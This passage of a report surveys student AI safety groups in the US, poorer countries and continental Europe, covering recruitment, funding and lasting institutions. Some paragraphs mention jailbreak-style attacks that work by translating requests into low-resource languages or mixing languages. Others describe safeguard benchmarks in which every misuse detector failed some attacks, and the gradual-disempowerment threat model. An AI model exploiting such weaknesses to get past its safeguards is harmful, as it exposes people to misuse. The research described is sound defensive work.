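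Richter overstated the gap. He wrote that no AI safety programme of this kind operated in the Deep South, which he equated with the eleven states of the former Confederacy. Those states include Georgia and Virginia, and both have student AI safety groups. More importantly, he had doubts about his own plan. He didn't know whether management students could engage seriously with technical work, or how to find researchers willing to give two hours a month to a student they had never met, at a university they had never heard of.

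### The University of Mississippi

Marcel's own group is the best-documented failure at a less selective American university. He started the effective altruism group in 2019 at a university with about 20,000 undergraduates, and worked on it 5 to 10 hours a week for most of the first semester. He put up flyers, took a table at the freshers' fair, held information sessions, and got the group into the honours college's newsletter. He spoke to classes with 150 to 200 students in total, and the university paid for pizza. He also wrote an unrelated article for a student publication in exchange for its editor's promise to come to a meeting.

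About half of the regulars came from the debate club. The student who had agreed to run the group with him dropped out, he couldn't find a replacement, and people stopped coming before the second semester.

Marcel thought the campus was the main reason for this. He had heard that students at more prestigious universities joined readily and that some volunteered to organise. He thought people inclined towards effective altruism rarely chose universities like Mississippi, and he had gone there himself partly for a generous scholarship. He also listed other causes: he might have been a poor organiser, he had only three semesters left and a thesis to write, and Covid arrived the semester after he started. He hadn't heard of introductory fellowships or retreats.

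Several of these problems would be easier to solve now, because a new organiser can get a mentor and money through Pathfinder, and students have far more reason to be curious about AI than they had about effective altruism in 2019. The Mississippi case shows how little one determined student can do alone, but it is weak evidence about how an AI safety group would do on a similar campus today.

### Georgia Tech

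Georgia Tech has the best record outside the universities where student groups began. Students started an effective altruism group there in August 2021, and from February to April 2022 it ran an AI safety course for 33 people. About 15 of them said afterwards that they planned to work in AI safety. About 30 had had no previous contact with the group, but it was only six months old when the course began, so few students are likely to have known of it.

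Gaurav Sett founded the AI Safety Initiative as a separate group in 2022. In 2024–25 it received over 160 applications and ran its course in 16 cohorts of six to eight students. Its organisers estimated that fewer than 20% of the people who took the course became engaged members, while more than 90% of engaged members and organisers had taken it. So the group uses the course to reach many students and pick the few it will invest in.

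In 2025–26 applications more than doubled, to 359. The group accepted about a third of applicants in autumn and three-quarters in spring. It says it turned away several excellent people in autumn because it lacked capacity, so a shortage of interested people was not limiting the group, at least in that term.

*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how the AI safety groups at the two universities grew over three months from a single reading circle of about 15 students. Their joint introductory course attracted over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, of whom about 60 (46%) were still attending near the end. Georgia Tech's technical cohorts retained a similar share, 50%, in 2025–26. Georgia Tech's group received 244 applications in autumn 2025, though 67 were from people who weren't students, and public interest in AI had grown a great deal since the Harvard and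 MIT course. Even so, an AI safety group at a public university in Atlanta can fill its courses and keep its members about as well as the groups at Harvard and MIT did in their first big term.

Mentors were harder to find. In 2024–25 the organisers knew of no professor who was actively interested in AI safety, and SPAR filled up too quickly to take all their members. To interest the faculty, they ran a role-playing exercise about the arrival of advanced AI, which senior professors attended even though some thought its premises ridiculous. A year later more than six professors had agreed verbally to contribute to a research centre on AI safety, and the dean of computing had approved it. Georgia Tech credits the group's members with 13 papers at leading conferences in two years, though some members work in professors' laboratories, so not all of that research is the group's own. But one doctoral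 student, Glenn Matlin, calls the group his "third lab" and regularly recruits undergraduates from it.

Organisers at Georgia Tech and the University of Chicago disagree about how much a first research project is worth. A Chicago organiser argued that SPAR is unlikely to take first-year students with no research experience, and that a student group can give them some, which may help them get a job in the field a year earlier. The Georgia Tech organisers see less value in this because fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who want to do research with their group have had no exposure to research. That share would be higher at a university with less research, so the Chicago argument would be stronger there. A group there would also have fewer professors to ask for help.

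Georgia Tech is highly selective, especially in engineering and computing. Its results are good evidence that organisers should look beyond the most famous universities, but much weaker evidence about how a group would fare at a university that admits most applicants.

### Wisconsin, Purdue and Boston

The University of Wisconsin–Madison, one of Lemien's eight, is a closer test of his argument. Students founded the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative there in spring 2023 to prepare members for careers in AI safety, and the group has since become known well outside the student body. Robey's *Researchers, policymakers gather to decode the future of AI* reports that more than 150 students, researchers and policymakers attended a symposium the group held with the university's school of computing in February 2026. Some speakers came from the state legislature. Members have also given AI safety briefings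 in Congress. *Keeping a close eye on AI*, in the local business magazine IB Madison, reports that at a Wisconsin Technology Council lunch, the group's director, Will Anderson, compared AI safety measures to the seatbelts and brakes that make people willing to use cars.

A group in a state capital can meet legislators who would have little reason to visit Harvard, and this is probably the best practical support for the claim that wider recruitment broadens the field. It is less clear how many careers the group has changed. Anderson spent the summer of 2025 on a research fellowship at the University of Chicago, according to his UW–Madison profile, *Anderson, William*. A former director, Jeremy Kintana, now works at Kairos. But both have led the group, and leaders were probably the members most likely to continue in the field anyway. The public accounts give no figures for ordinary members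 comparable to Georgia Tech's.

Purdue, also one of the eight, has a smaller AI safety group. AI Safety Purdue's *Intro to AI Safety Seminar (Spring 2026)* invited students with some programming or machine learning knowledge, but was open to anyone. Opening the seminar to everyone suits a large campus, where the organisers can't know in advance who will be interested.

Chin and Rodskog name the AI safety groups at Boston University and Wisconsin as strong groups outside the highest tier of universities, but do not describe the Boston University group's results. Boston University is across the river from MIT and a short journey from Harvard, so its students can meet the researchers and organisers who have gathered around the AI safety groups there. If the Boston University group is doing well, its success may be better evidence of the value of experienced neighbours than of what a group at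 a less famous university can do alone.

In Britain, Warwick's effective altruism group was running AI safety activities in 2022, and the AISafety.com directory listed a group at Durham in May 2026. There is little public record of either group. Both universities are selective, so even good results there would be weak evidence of how groups would fare at Britain's many less selective universities.

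### Groups that lapsed

Groups at prestigious universities also fail. The AI safety group at the University of Pennsylvania, an Ivy League university, was quite active until late 2024 and then stopped. *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* (Hazem and galchen2, 2026) describes two second-year students' effort to revive it, which had to begin with recovering the old group's email account, Slack workspace and page in the university's list of clubs. At the University of Virginia, an effective altruism group ran an AI safety course in 2022. By 2025 that group needed reviving, and the university had no separate AI safety group until a new founder started one.

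These lapses, like the one at Stanford in 2016, suggest that losing organisers is a danger on any campus. Georgia Tech's organisers recommend writing down how to do every recurring task and keeping a directory of contacts, so that a group keeps its knowledge when its leaders graduate. A group at a selective university may still recover more easily, because the next interested student is likely to come along sooner. Penn's new organisers could also count on an active effective altruism group, two mentors, and a university centre for trustworthy AI that had run a reading group over the summer.

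Hazem had less success finding students to start effective altruism groups elsewhere in the Philadelphia area. Nobody came forward at Drexel, Haverford, Bryn Mawr or Swarthmore. Swarthmore and Haverford are among the most selective colleges in the country, so a lack of able students can't explain the failure. Both are also very small.

A large campus is more likely to have someone who would found a group, an advantage that Lemien's calculation doesn't capture. If one undergraduate in 20,000 were willing and able to do so, a university with 8,000 undergraduates would have a 33% chance of enrolling at least one such person, and a university with 36,000 would have an 83% chance. A group's reach may grow more slowly than its university, but one founder is enough to start it. This advantage disappears if potential founders are four or five times as common at the smaller university. Nguyen's experience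 in Singapore suggests that they might be. The national effective altruism group would have supported a club at any high school that asked, and only one did. Nguyen saw students from elite schools as the most likely to act without prompting.

### The AI Safety Seeding Initiative

Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog launched the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, in July 2026 to seek out founders for new student groups. They had counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Even among the top 30, the universities without a group had about 200,000 students in total.

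Chin and Rodskog think that many of these universities already have suitable founders. Some are put off by the work or unaware of the support, and others have never considered starting a group. The students best suited to the job tend to be busy with other ambitious projects. Kairos supports organisers once they apply to Pathfinder but, according to Chin and Rodskog, does not have the staff to search for them systematically.

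A founder can appear late and by luck, as Chin did. He first came across AI safety in the summer of 2025, went to a workshop in Boston that October, and founded the Virginia AI Security Initiative in his last year at the University of Virginia. If he had heard of the field a year later, he would have graduated before he could start a group.

The initiative looks for candidates on LinkedIn, Twitter and Reddit and in online AI safety communities, and asks people in the field for names. It wants introductions even to students at its priority universities who have no interest in AI safety, because they may know someone suitable or can post in student groups that outsiders can't see. It then uses a short call to assess whether a candidate cares about the problem, knows enough about it, shows initiative and has time.

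Those who pass get help finding a co-founder, building a website, planning the first term and applying to Pathfinder. For especially promising groups, the staff, or volunteers from other universities, can do some of the organising during the autumn. This would directly address the reason Marcel failed at Mississippi, but it is the most expensive part of the plan, and a group that depends on outside organisers may struggle when they leave.

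The priority list has 36 institutions. It includes large public universities such as Ohio State, Penn State, Michigan State and Texas A&M, and two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Spelman College. But it also includes Duke, Johns Hopkins and Penn, and ten small liberal arts colleges, most of them extremely selective, such as Williams, Pomona and Swarthmore. Ohio State is the only one of Lemien's eight on the list. The list goes well beyond the universities where student groups began, but most of its institutions are highly ranked, and it follows prestige more closely than size. Regional universities such as Auburn University at Montgomery are not on it.

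Chin and Rodskog do accept referrals from any university. One reader offered to pass their announcement to his father, a semi-retired professor at City College of New York, a public college that isn't on the list. Another asked whether the project was only for the United States. Chin replied that it had started that way because the team was small and knew American universities best, but that it was moving towards working globally.

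Penn's revival is an early result of the initiative. Its organisers thank the initiative, and people they had met at effective altruism conferences, for pushing them to start. In August 2026 they were joining Pathfinder and looking for others to help lead discussions. Groups that the initiative helps this year will recruit their first members in autumn 2026, so attendance figures will take months and career figures longer. Among established groups, Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative invited students to its *AISI Fall Kickoff* on 3 September. Penn's restart shows that the initiative can help bring back a group at an Ivy League university with an active effective altruism club. Ohio State or Howard would be a harder test of whether there are potential founders whom nobody has yet reached.

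## The case for local communities in poorer countries, and the case for going slowly

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative began with American universities and now hopes to work globally. A founder in Manila or Ibadan could run the same kind of group as one in Ohio, with the same syllabus and a mentor on a video call. Many people who work on AI safety in poorer countries instead want local communities that choose their own problems. Others advise newcomers there to go slowly, because a clumsy start may be hard to undo.

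Field-builders usually call poorer countries "low- and middle-income countries", after the World Bank's income groups. They use the term loosely for countries that previously had almost no AI safety field, so it covers places as different as Brazil, India and Nigeria.

### What local communities could add

Many able students choose large state universities because they cost less, and the argument for looking for talent there also applies to poorer countries. A student in Lagos who wants to study abroad has to apply for a visa as well as pay the fees, so presumably even more of the ablest students stay at home. Few people are looking for them. Anthonio Oladimeji, who leads AI safety work in Nigeria, wrote that the people doing such work in Africa could be counted on two hands. A reader replied with a list of African programmes, including one that was new to Oladimeji, who concluded that the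 field there was more active than it looked from outside.

Local students also speak languages in which AI models are less safe. Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but researchers do most of the safety work in English. In a survey that *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites, 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews research on African and other languages with little training text. According to studies it cites, models give unsafe answers much more often to malicious requests in these languages, and safeguards also weaken when a user mixes languages in one message. Attackers can use a translation program, so a weakness in Yoruba can affect people who don't speak it.

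Safety training in English only partly solves this. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) cites experiments in which methods for reducing bias and toxic language carried over to other languages to some extent, but often made the model's writing worse. The paper therefore introduces a safety test for Taiwanese Mandarin and a model that detects unsafe content. Work like this needs native speakers to write the questions and judge the answers. A computer science or linguistics department could do it without a student AI safety group. A group would contribute by telling able students that the problem exists and helping them find a supervisor.

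National policy needs local experts too. In 2023 most research on governing catastrophic AI risk was about the United States, China and Europe, and Open Philanthropy preferred to hire policy specialists in those places. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* that this was a mistake. Rules in India, Singapore or Brazil would matter if developers trained advanced models in local data centres, if local programmers adapted openly released models, or if companies kept hiring people there to rate models' answers as part of training. Poorer countries have also influenced international rules on climate change and patents, so they might strengthen a treaty on AI, or weaken one if their governments came to see very capable AI as essential for development.

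Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries other than the United States and China no longer have the leverage to steer how those two develop AI. He wants local experts to protect their countries from criminal misuse of AI and from a sudden loss of jobs and revenue. He disagrees with Abungu and colleagues about what a national expert should work on, but both approaches require such experts. In a country where few people know about AI risk, even a recent graduate might be useful to a ministry.

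Officials may also trust a compatriot more than a visitor from Berkeley, though much of this trust depends on what the compatriot asks for. Oladimeji finds that talk of existential risk sounds abstract and Western to Nigerian officials, who respond at once to the fear that the value of Nigerian labour and data will flow to San Francisco. Leicht similarly warns that advocates lose standing at home when they ask their government to use its influence for a global cause. A local group with an American grant and syllabus may lose trust in the same way.

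### Three aims a group can have

A Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in Latin America in 2026 found that some people were trying to send talent to institutions abroad, some to build separate capacity at home, and others to reshape the imported agenda. Campus group organisers can have any of these aims, and which one they have affects what they do each week.

Groups that want to send people abroad will probably teach the standard syllabus in English, coach members for programmes such as SPAR, and help them with visas. Results are easy to count and can come quickly because the mentors and employers already exist. But the group may lose an organiser with each success, and the country gains little unless the people who leave come back or keep helping from a distance.

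Separate local capacity means laboratories, computing power and perhaps national AI models, on the theory that a country can't shape technology it doesn't have. A student club can't build these, but its organisers could recruit students for a sympathetic professor or lobby for a research centre, as Georgia Tech's organisers did. This would be slow, which is a problem for anyone who expects very capable AI within a few years. The organisers would also have to make sure that the resulting work addressed safety, because a government that builds its own language model for reasons of sovereignty may never test whether the model is dangerous.

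Reshaping the agenda means learning foreign methods, applying them to problems at home, and producing results that researchers abroad also need. The Brazilian researcher calls this *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, after the modernists of the 1920s who wanted to devour foreign culture and make it their own. A group with this aim can keep much of the standard course but needs local projects.

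In a red-teaming session, for example, people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Members who hope to go abroad might reproduce a published attack in English and describe it in their applications. Those who want a local laboratory might do the exercise with a professor who could continue the work. Those who want to reshape the agenda might try the attack in Tagalog and publish what they find.

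One group can do some of each. AI Safety Diliman, a new group at the University of the Philippines supported by Kairos, trains people for alignment research or governance work. Danielle Castillo, a researcher taking part in one of its events, has joined efforts to lobby the Philippine Congress on AI. A small group still has to choose what to do first, because its members have only a few evenings for both coaching applicants and courting professors.

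### The displacement objection

Critics say that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention, money and talent away from the harms AI is already doing. This objection is particularly awkward for groups in countries where AI is controversial for other reasons. In Latin America, for example, people mostly argue about bias, surveillance, lost jobs and foreign companies' use of local data.

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". Critics in the article complained that people worried about AI obsess over one kind of catastrophe and ignore many others. A week earlier, a *Nature* editorial had asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the talk of doom as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies.

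*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the objection step by step. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. These effects would distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk increases investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk. Uuk isn't a neutral judge, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning.

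Experiments on public opinion have also given the objection little support. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, some read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Those who read about catastrophe came to think AI more capable of causing one, but their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In one experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and a larger repeat of the experiment found no such fall.

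Participants in the experiments read five headlines, which is very different from running a ministry or choosing a career. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments don't show whether talk of catastrophe changes what institutions fund and regulate. None of the participants lived in a poorer country. For a student group, the scarce resource is its members' time. If an AI safety group takes all twenty students on a campus who could audit loan-approval software, the objection has some force, unless those students would otherwise have spent their evenings on something unrelated.

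The main reply is that both concerns can have the same source. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without a sudden takeover by machines. People influence economies and governments by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because neither works without them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives it reasons to educate people and to listen to them. If AI does more of this work, those reasons weaken. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can use their profits to influence the law. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens.

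A poorer country might do even worse than an oil state. Oil revenue at least reaches the government, but if foreign companies replace local workers with AI, the government loses taxes on wages and may have no way to tax the profits. Leicht makes a similar point about countries without a leading AI company. An organiser could therefore start a course with lost jobs or dependence on foreign technology and go on to loss of human control as part of the same topic.

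This reply has limits, because accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it, so a student who accepts their argument may have less immediate work to do than one who is auditing the loan software. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already linked the two concerns differently, arguing that the present harms of AI can make other existential risks worse. The paper was presented as a first step and left estimates of likelihood to later work. Even if the concerns are related, organisers still have to decide how many weeks to give to each.

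### Three phases, seen from Brazil

Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer, makes the fullest case for caution. He says he co-founded Condor Camp, which trained talented Brazilian students for work on AI governance, partly to make the field more international. He now manages research on international AI governance, according to his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In 2023 he wrote an essay on how to build an AI safety field in low- and middle-income countries, drawing on a year with the camp and conversations with dozens of organisers elsewhere. He described three phases.

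The growth phase lasted until November 2022. Money was fairly easy to get, and funders supported experiments in new countries partly to find out what would work. Smart generalists with little background in AI safety led many of these projects. The risks seemed low, because most of these countries had no clear way into work on advanced AI. But organisers often introduced AI safety as a way to protect future generations, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war, and this was hard to argue where poverty was so much more pressing. Araujo himself sometimes emphasised other causes.

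The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had become one of the largest donors to effective altruism and AI safety, and after his money disappeared, other funders became slower and more wary. Araujo thought experimental projects suffered most, and many of those were in poorer countries. Some closed and others paused. Organisers who helped pay their families' bills could not wait months for a decision, so a few projects received money after the people who were to run them had moved on.

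Reputations also suffered. Other prominent people in effective altruism were involved in scandals over racism and sexual harassment, and students in countries with no AI safety field had little else to judge the subject by. Araujo heard of professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico who warned newcomers that AI safety lacked rigor and resembled a doomsday cult. He wrote two memos urging more caution, one titled "We should slow down global AIS field-building".

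The mainstream phase began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. ChatGPT had already made AI familiar. Organisers could now discuss even extreme scenarios without seeming odd, and people found it easier to change careers. Funding was also returning for projects that met a higher standard. But so many interest groups were talking about AI that officials and professors found it hard to tell which were serious.

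### What could go wrong

Araujo's main worry in this new phase was a bad first impression. If an official's first meeting on AI safety is with unprepared enthusiasts, the official may turn to another interest group and settle on a poor policy before meeting anyone better informed. Unprepared enthusiasts could also make a bad first impression on the only machine learning professor on a campus.

He also worried about where recruits end up. He had met people from poorer countries who found the arguments for AI safety convincing, went abroad on fellowships, and then took jobs in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. At one conference, at least three people told him they wanted to work on "AI apps". Governments might respond similarly and treat AI as a race in which they have to catch up. Araujo compared this with how Brazilian presidents of both left and right have presented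 protecting the Amazon as a luxury for rich countries.

Finally, a group may have little counterfactual effect, because the most talented students would find opportunities abroad anyway. This partly offsets the worry about capabilities research, since a group isn't to blame for a student's job at a foreign AI company if she would have taken it without the group's help. The worry is greater when a group attracts students who would otherwise have stayed away from AI, and they then go into capabilities work.

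Araujo advised most newcomers to start with something modest, such as a course for a few colleagues, and not to advertise it widely at first. He said they should show their plans to experienced people early, even if asking for criticism feels risky, and approach important decision-makers only once they have a track record and encouragement from those experienced people. He thought newcomers who went straight to lobbying or policy research were usually making a mistake.

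Araujo had doubts about his own advice. He wondered whether organisers should move faster while the public was interested and the terms of the debate were still open, or stop altogether if their work mostly speeds up AI. He also thought countries might differ too much for his generalisations to fit any of them. One reader thought organisers should worry less about accidentally advancing AI, now that everybody was interested in it. Araujo partly agreed, but still thought careless outreach could do damage.

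Araujo had spoken to organisers in many countries, but he offered only anecdotes to show that groups lose recruits to capabilities research. Still, most campus groups start with a small course anyway, so they can easily follow the advice, though it is harder for founders who want to influence national policy in their first year.

### What has changed since 2023

New organisers can now get money and a mentor through Pathfinder for the kind of slow start Araujo recommended. They also have more peers in their regions. Condor Global SEA held a camp in Singapore for students from Southeast Asia, and LANAIS's founders launched the Latin American network because they found local efforts isolated and underfunded.

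Fewer people now need persuading that AI matters, and the link with effective altruism has weakened, but the groups still depend on a few foreign donors. Kairos relies on Coefficient Giving, so if that funder withdrew, many campuses would lose support at the same time, much as happened in 2022.

More recently, organisers who want their best members to stay have worried about losing them to work focused on the United States. According to Leicht, many bright people who understand AI and want to help their own countries end up in such work because funders and mentorship programmes offer them little else. Students without savings also take a bigger risk when they change careers. In a reply to Podar, one reader suggested being slower to recommend AI safety to people it could leave in financial hardship, since the usual career guides suit those who can afford months without work.

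### Four questions that divide the views

If nearly all suitable students attend a few universities, funders should start there. If they are more widely spread, a large state university or a national university in a poorer country may offer more people whom nobody has reached. The Open Philanthropy surveys can't show how widely suitable students are spread, because the funder and its contacts chose the respondents. Selective remote programmes could provide better evidence, since people can apply from anywhere. SPAR, for instance, could publish applications and acceptances by university and country, ideally with work that mentors had graded without seeing names. Analysts would still have to allow for who had heard of the programme, since a lone applicant from a campus with no group is probably unusually keen.

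Starting many small groups makes little sense if most of them stop when the founder graduates. The lapses at Stanford and Pennsylvania show that prestige doesn't prevent this. Nobody has published survival rates by region, so it's unclear whether groups far from a hub last. Kairos could record when every group starts and stops, including those that disappear without telling anyone, and count how many survive two changes of organiser. Comparing remote groups that have a paid organiser or a committed professor with those that have neither would show whether this support can make up for distance.

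The people these groups train need mentors, money, visas and jobs. In a funding application, Condor Camp reported that 4% of its alumni were in AI safety positions, counting part-time places on SPAR. Another 23% had done some AI safety research, and 25% were working on community building. The camp selected its participants, so an open campus course would probably do worse. If a group trains mostly future organisers, the people those organisers recruit will eventually need jobs. One commentator on China thought the field there would gain prestige only when it offered well-paid technical jobs, and would look like play-acting until then. A three-year follow-up of everyone who took a course, including those who gave up, could record rejections, visa refusals and unpaid months as well as jobs, and show where people get stuck.

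Whether weak outreach does harm is the hardest question to measure, because a professor who comes away unimpressed rarely tells the organisers. Someone independent would have to interview professors and officials who had met a group, including those who wanted nothing more to do with it, and compare their views with those of colleagues at similar universities without one. Organisers of over-subscribed courses could test the worry about capabilities research by choosing at random among applicants of similar quality. A few years later, they could check whether the people they admitted were more likely than those they turned away to be working on AI safety, or on making AI more powerful.

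## Student groups in continental Europe

Outside the United States, student AI safety groups have spread furthest in continental Europe. All the groups with a known founding date began in 2022 or later. Few of the host universities are as famous as Harvard or Oxford.

Students organised differently from country to country. In the Netherlands, they founded clubs at one university after another, much as American students did. In France, organisers moved from campus events to residential bootcamps and then to a research centre within about two years. AISafety.com's *Communities* directory lists national groups that students can join in Hungary, Poland, Croatia and Bulgaria, but no campus clubs in those countries.

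### The Dutch clubs

Students at Delft, a technical university, started their group in late 2022. The following spring, *Humans of TU Delft*, a series in the university's paper, Delta, profiled one of the organisers, Jan Wehner. The group was then about four months old and had five organisers and 20 to 30 active members. It was running its introductory course for the second time, held a weekly session on a single topic, and had run two hackathons. In one, teams designed tests of whether an AI system is safe to release. Wehner was in the second year of his master's degree, so others have presumably taken over since. The directory still listed the group as active in 2026.

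The University of Amsterdam's group, AI Safety Amsterdam, followed in September 2023. One of its founders, Leonard Bereska, was a doctoral student in AI, according to Stoop (2024) in the student paper Folia. The group runs an introductory course, talks and hackathons, and a small team of master's students does supervised research on how language models work internally. From the start, it could draw on the experience of an adviser who had helped coordinate the Delft group.

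The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG), in the far north of the country, is better documented. A company profile, Populer's *AI Safety Initiative Groningen*, dates the group to 2022. Its website once listed 16 team members, six of whom worked or studied in law, mostly technology law. Members could join research and discussion groups that met every two weeks for about two hours, with doctoral students and professionals as mentors (AISIG's *Research & Discussion Groups* mentions cafés and offices as venues). The group also held a pub quiz and a dinner with other student associations, which helped it reach people who might never have come to a talk on AI risk.

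The Groningen group, AISIG, accepted a grant from Open Philanthropy and published a long discussion of whether it should have. Academics are often wary of money connected with large technology companies, so AISIG's *About us* disclosed that Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook and has invested in the AI company Anthropic, and that its longtime chief executive was married to one of Anthropic's founders. The grant required only a report of at least two paragraphs on how the group had used the money, and the organisers concluded that it left them independent. But a funder doesn't need to attach conditions if it supports only groups that already share its priorities. The organisers partly acknowledged this when they wrote that Open Philanthropy was inclined to support them because catastrophic risk was one of their main concerns.

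One of the 16, Alexander Müller, was then an undergraduate and now directs Safe AI Netherlands, a national organisation with chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. Müller reports that more than 100 students have taken its course, in at least nine cohorts. These numbers don't measure career outcomes, but they show that the work continued beyond a single group of friends.

Dutch organisers, like those at Georgia Tech, soon had to work out what to offer people after the introductory course. Representatives of five university groups and several advocacy organisations began meeting regularly to coordinate. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* puts the lack of follow-up to the course first among their four priorities, ahead of winning over established academics. The Netherlands is small enough for organisers to make a day trip to most of the other groups, so they can share speakers and events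 more easily than groups in neighbouring American states.

### Switzerland, Germany and the gaps on the map

Both of Switzerland's federal institutes of technology have a group. The ETH Zurich group includes students, researchers and professionals, and runs courses, seminars and research projects. The directory rates it "very active". In Lausanne, people who had attended the first French bootcamp founded a group and ran their own bootcamp in February 2023. The directory now lists Safe AI Lausanne, a student-led group that is part of the local effective altruism group and serves both universities in the city.

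In Germany, the groups at Aachen and Tübingen were very active in May 2026 and the one at Saarland University was active, but those in Munich and Würzburg were inactive. Munich's group had described itself as a hub for research, coworking and reading. The city has two of the country's best-known universities and a large technology industry but, as at Stanford, a large pool of able students was not enough to keep the group going. The directory doesn't explain why either German group stopped. Munich's may have lost its organiser, as Uppsala's did, or its members may have moved to the national organisation, Safe AI Germany.

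The directory lists no student group in Copenhagen or Prague. Denmark has a national discussion group with an online reading group, so Danes can take part without a club on their own campus. The main public source on the Turin group is a testimonial on the Pathfinder Fellowship page, in which an organiser named Carola praises the advice she received and says it gave her ideas for her career in AI safety. She gives no figures for the group.

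### EffiSciences and the French route

French organisers published more about what worked than anyone else on the continent. EffiSciences, a nonprofit founded in January 2022, aimed to direct research towards pressing problems, including AI risk, pandemics and climate change. By June 2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023) compares the many ways the nonprofit's AI safety staff had tried to reach students.

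| Activity | Students | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Two residential bootcamps | 36 | 16 highly involved in AI safety |
| Three accredited university courses | 40 | 5 seeking further training, 2 due to teach the course |
| Two educational hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Introductory talks | 250 | About 10 still in contact |
| Four self-study groups | 20 | Little progress |

About 44% of bootcamp participants became highly involved, compared with 2% of hackathon participants. The bootcamps also look cheaper, at about €2,000 per person involved, compared with €4,000 for the hackathons, if the published costs are complete. But the comparison favors the bootcamps because they admitted people who were already motivated, some of whom may have become interested at a talk or a hackathon.

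The self-study groups failed. Most of their 20 members had already been to a bootcamp, and EffiSciences gave them a lot of freedom, expecting each group of five to hold its members accountable. The groups that met online had trouble scheduling and soon stopped. Other members lost motivation once they were on their own, and nobody used the offer of help. Dana and colleagues recommend setting a minimum amount of reading each week and having a mentor visit at least every three weeks. They had more success with a Friday meeting at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, where people attended a talk and discussion, then spent the afternoon working side by side. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15.

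EffiSciences also got an AI safety course onto the official timetable at two branches of the ENS and in the MVA master's programme, which Dana and colleagues call the most prestigious in AI in France. The course had ten two-hour sessions and converted few students. Many students wanted internships in France and could find none in AI safety. The organisers still valued the course because it gave them standing with the universities. Support from a professor or department may be more useful to a French group than to an American one, which can operate with just a room booking at the student union.

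After its first year, EffiSciences said it had reached 700 students, 30 of whom were turning their careers towards AI safety. A funding page on Manifund, a site where donors support small projects, listed two-year totals of more than 1,000 students and more than 30 careers. The number of students had grown by at least 40%, but the number of careers had barely grown. The organisers may have counted more strictly the second time, or run out of places to send people. In 2023 they had already described the existing programmes as clogged.

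Several of them responded by founding an employer, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), in Paris in March 2024. Its executive director is Segerie, who had led the AI work at EffiSciences. Within its first year CeSIA had eight employees. It took over the accredited courses, started a textbook, and built a test of the software that companies use to detect misuse of language models. Every safeguard it tested did badly on at least one set of attacks. CeSIA also advised the government on a national body to evaluate AI and helped French YouTubers make videos, one of which reached three million views.

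CeSIA is the clearest European case of student outreach leading to a lasting institution, but it is much weaker evidence that groups can thrive at ordinary universities. EffiSciences told prospective mentors in its *Application to become an AI Safety Project Mentor* that its students came from the best French engineering schools and universities. Dana and colleagues advise organisers to focus on a very small number of exceptionally bright or motivated people because internships and doctoral places are so scarce, an argument also made in the English-speaking world.

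### The ML4Good bootcamps

The bootcamps, called Machine Learning for Good or ML4Good, started in 2022 as a shorter and cheaper version of a programme in Berkeley. Two teachers and 16 to 20 students spent ten days in a rented lodge in the countryside. At first the students programmed for about seven hours a day. Beginners learned a standard machine learning library and eventually wrote a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, from scratch. In the evenings the students covered the readings of an introductory fellowship and heard from researchers. In the last days they read more and did small projects.

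The organisers thought most of the value came from getting people started, not from the technical teaching. Participants realised they could be doing useful work within two years. EffiSciences estimated that its first two camps had added the equivalent of 7.4 full-time people to AI safety, after allowing for what participants would have done anyway. The camps cost about €900 a participant, or €32,400 in all, which is roughly €4,400 for each full-time equivalent. The organisers made the estimate themselves, without a comparison group, and it covers only the months after the camps. They counted further courses and blog posts as involvement, along with internships and policy jobs.

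ML4Good has since become a separate organisation. Carolina Oliveira, a former staff member, said in an interview that each camp drew 130 to 150 applications. Staff interviewed about 40 applicants and accepted 20. Staff added the 15-minute interview because language models had made written applications harder to judge, and they cared more about applicants' motives and plans than their technical background. Those accepted had to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation.

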